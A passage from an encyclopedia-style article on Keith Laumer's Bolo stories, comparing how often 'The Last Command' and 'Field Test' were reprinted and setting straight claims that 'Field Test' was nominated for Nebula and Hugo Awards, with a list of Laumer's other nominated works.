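Editors have reprinted "The Last Command" more often than "Field Test". The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Keith Laumer* lists the earlier story in five anthologies, including a best-of-the-year volume for 1967 and *My Favorite Science Fiction Story* (1999). "Field Test" appears in two, both on military themes. This fits Brown's preference for "The Last Command", although that story has also been available to reprint for nine more years.

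"Field Test" was not nominated for a Nebula or Hugo Award, though some accounts say it was nominated for both. Professional science fiction writers vote on the Nebula, and members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugo. The story does not appear in any category in SFWA's *1976 Nebula Awards* or The Hugo Awards' *1977 Hugo Awards*, which list the ballots for fiction published in 1976. Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", another story about a machine, won both awards for novelette. "Tricentennial", by Joe Haldeman, who later helped to reprint "Field Test", was on both short story ballots.

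The Science Fiction Awards Database does list nominations for Laumer's other work. The novel *A Plague of Demons*, "The Day Before Forever", "Once There Was a Giant" and "In the Queue" were nominated for Nebulas, and "In the Queue" and "The Wonderful Secret" were nominated for Hugos. None of these is a Bolo story, but *A Plague of Demons* resembles one. In it, aliens put a kidnapped man's brain into one of their tanks, and he breaks free of their control and turns its guns on them.
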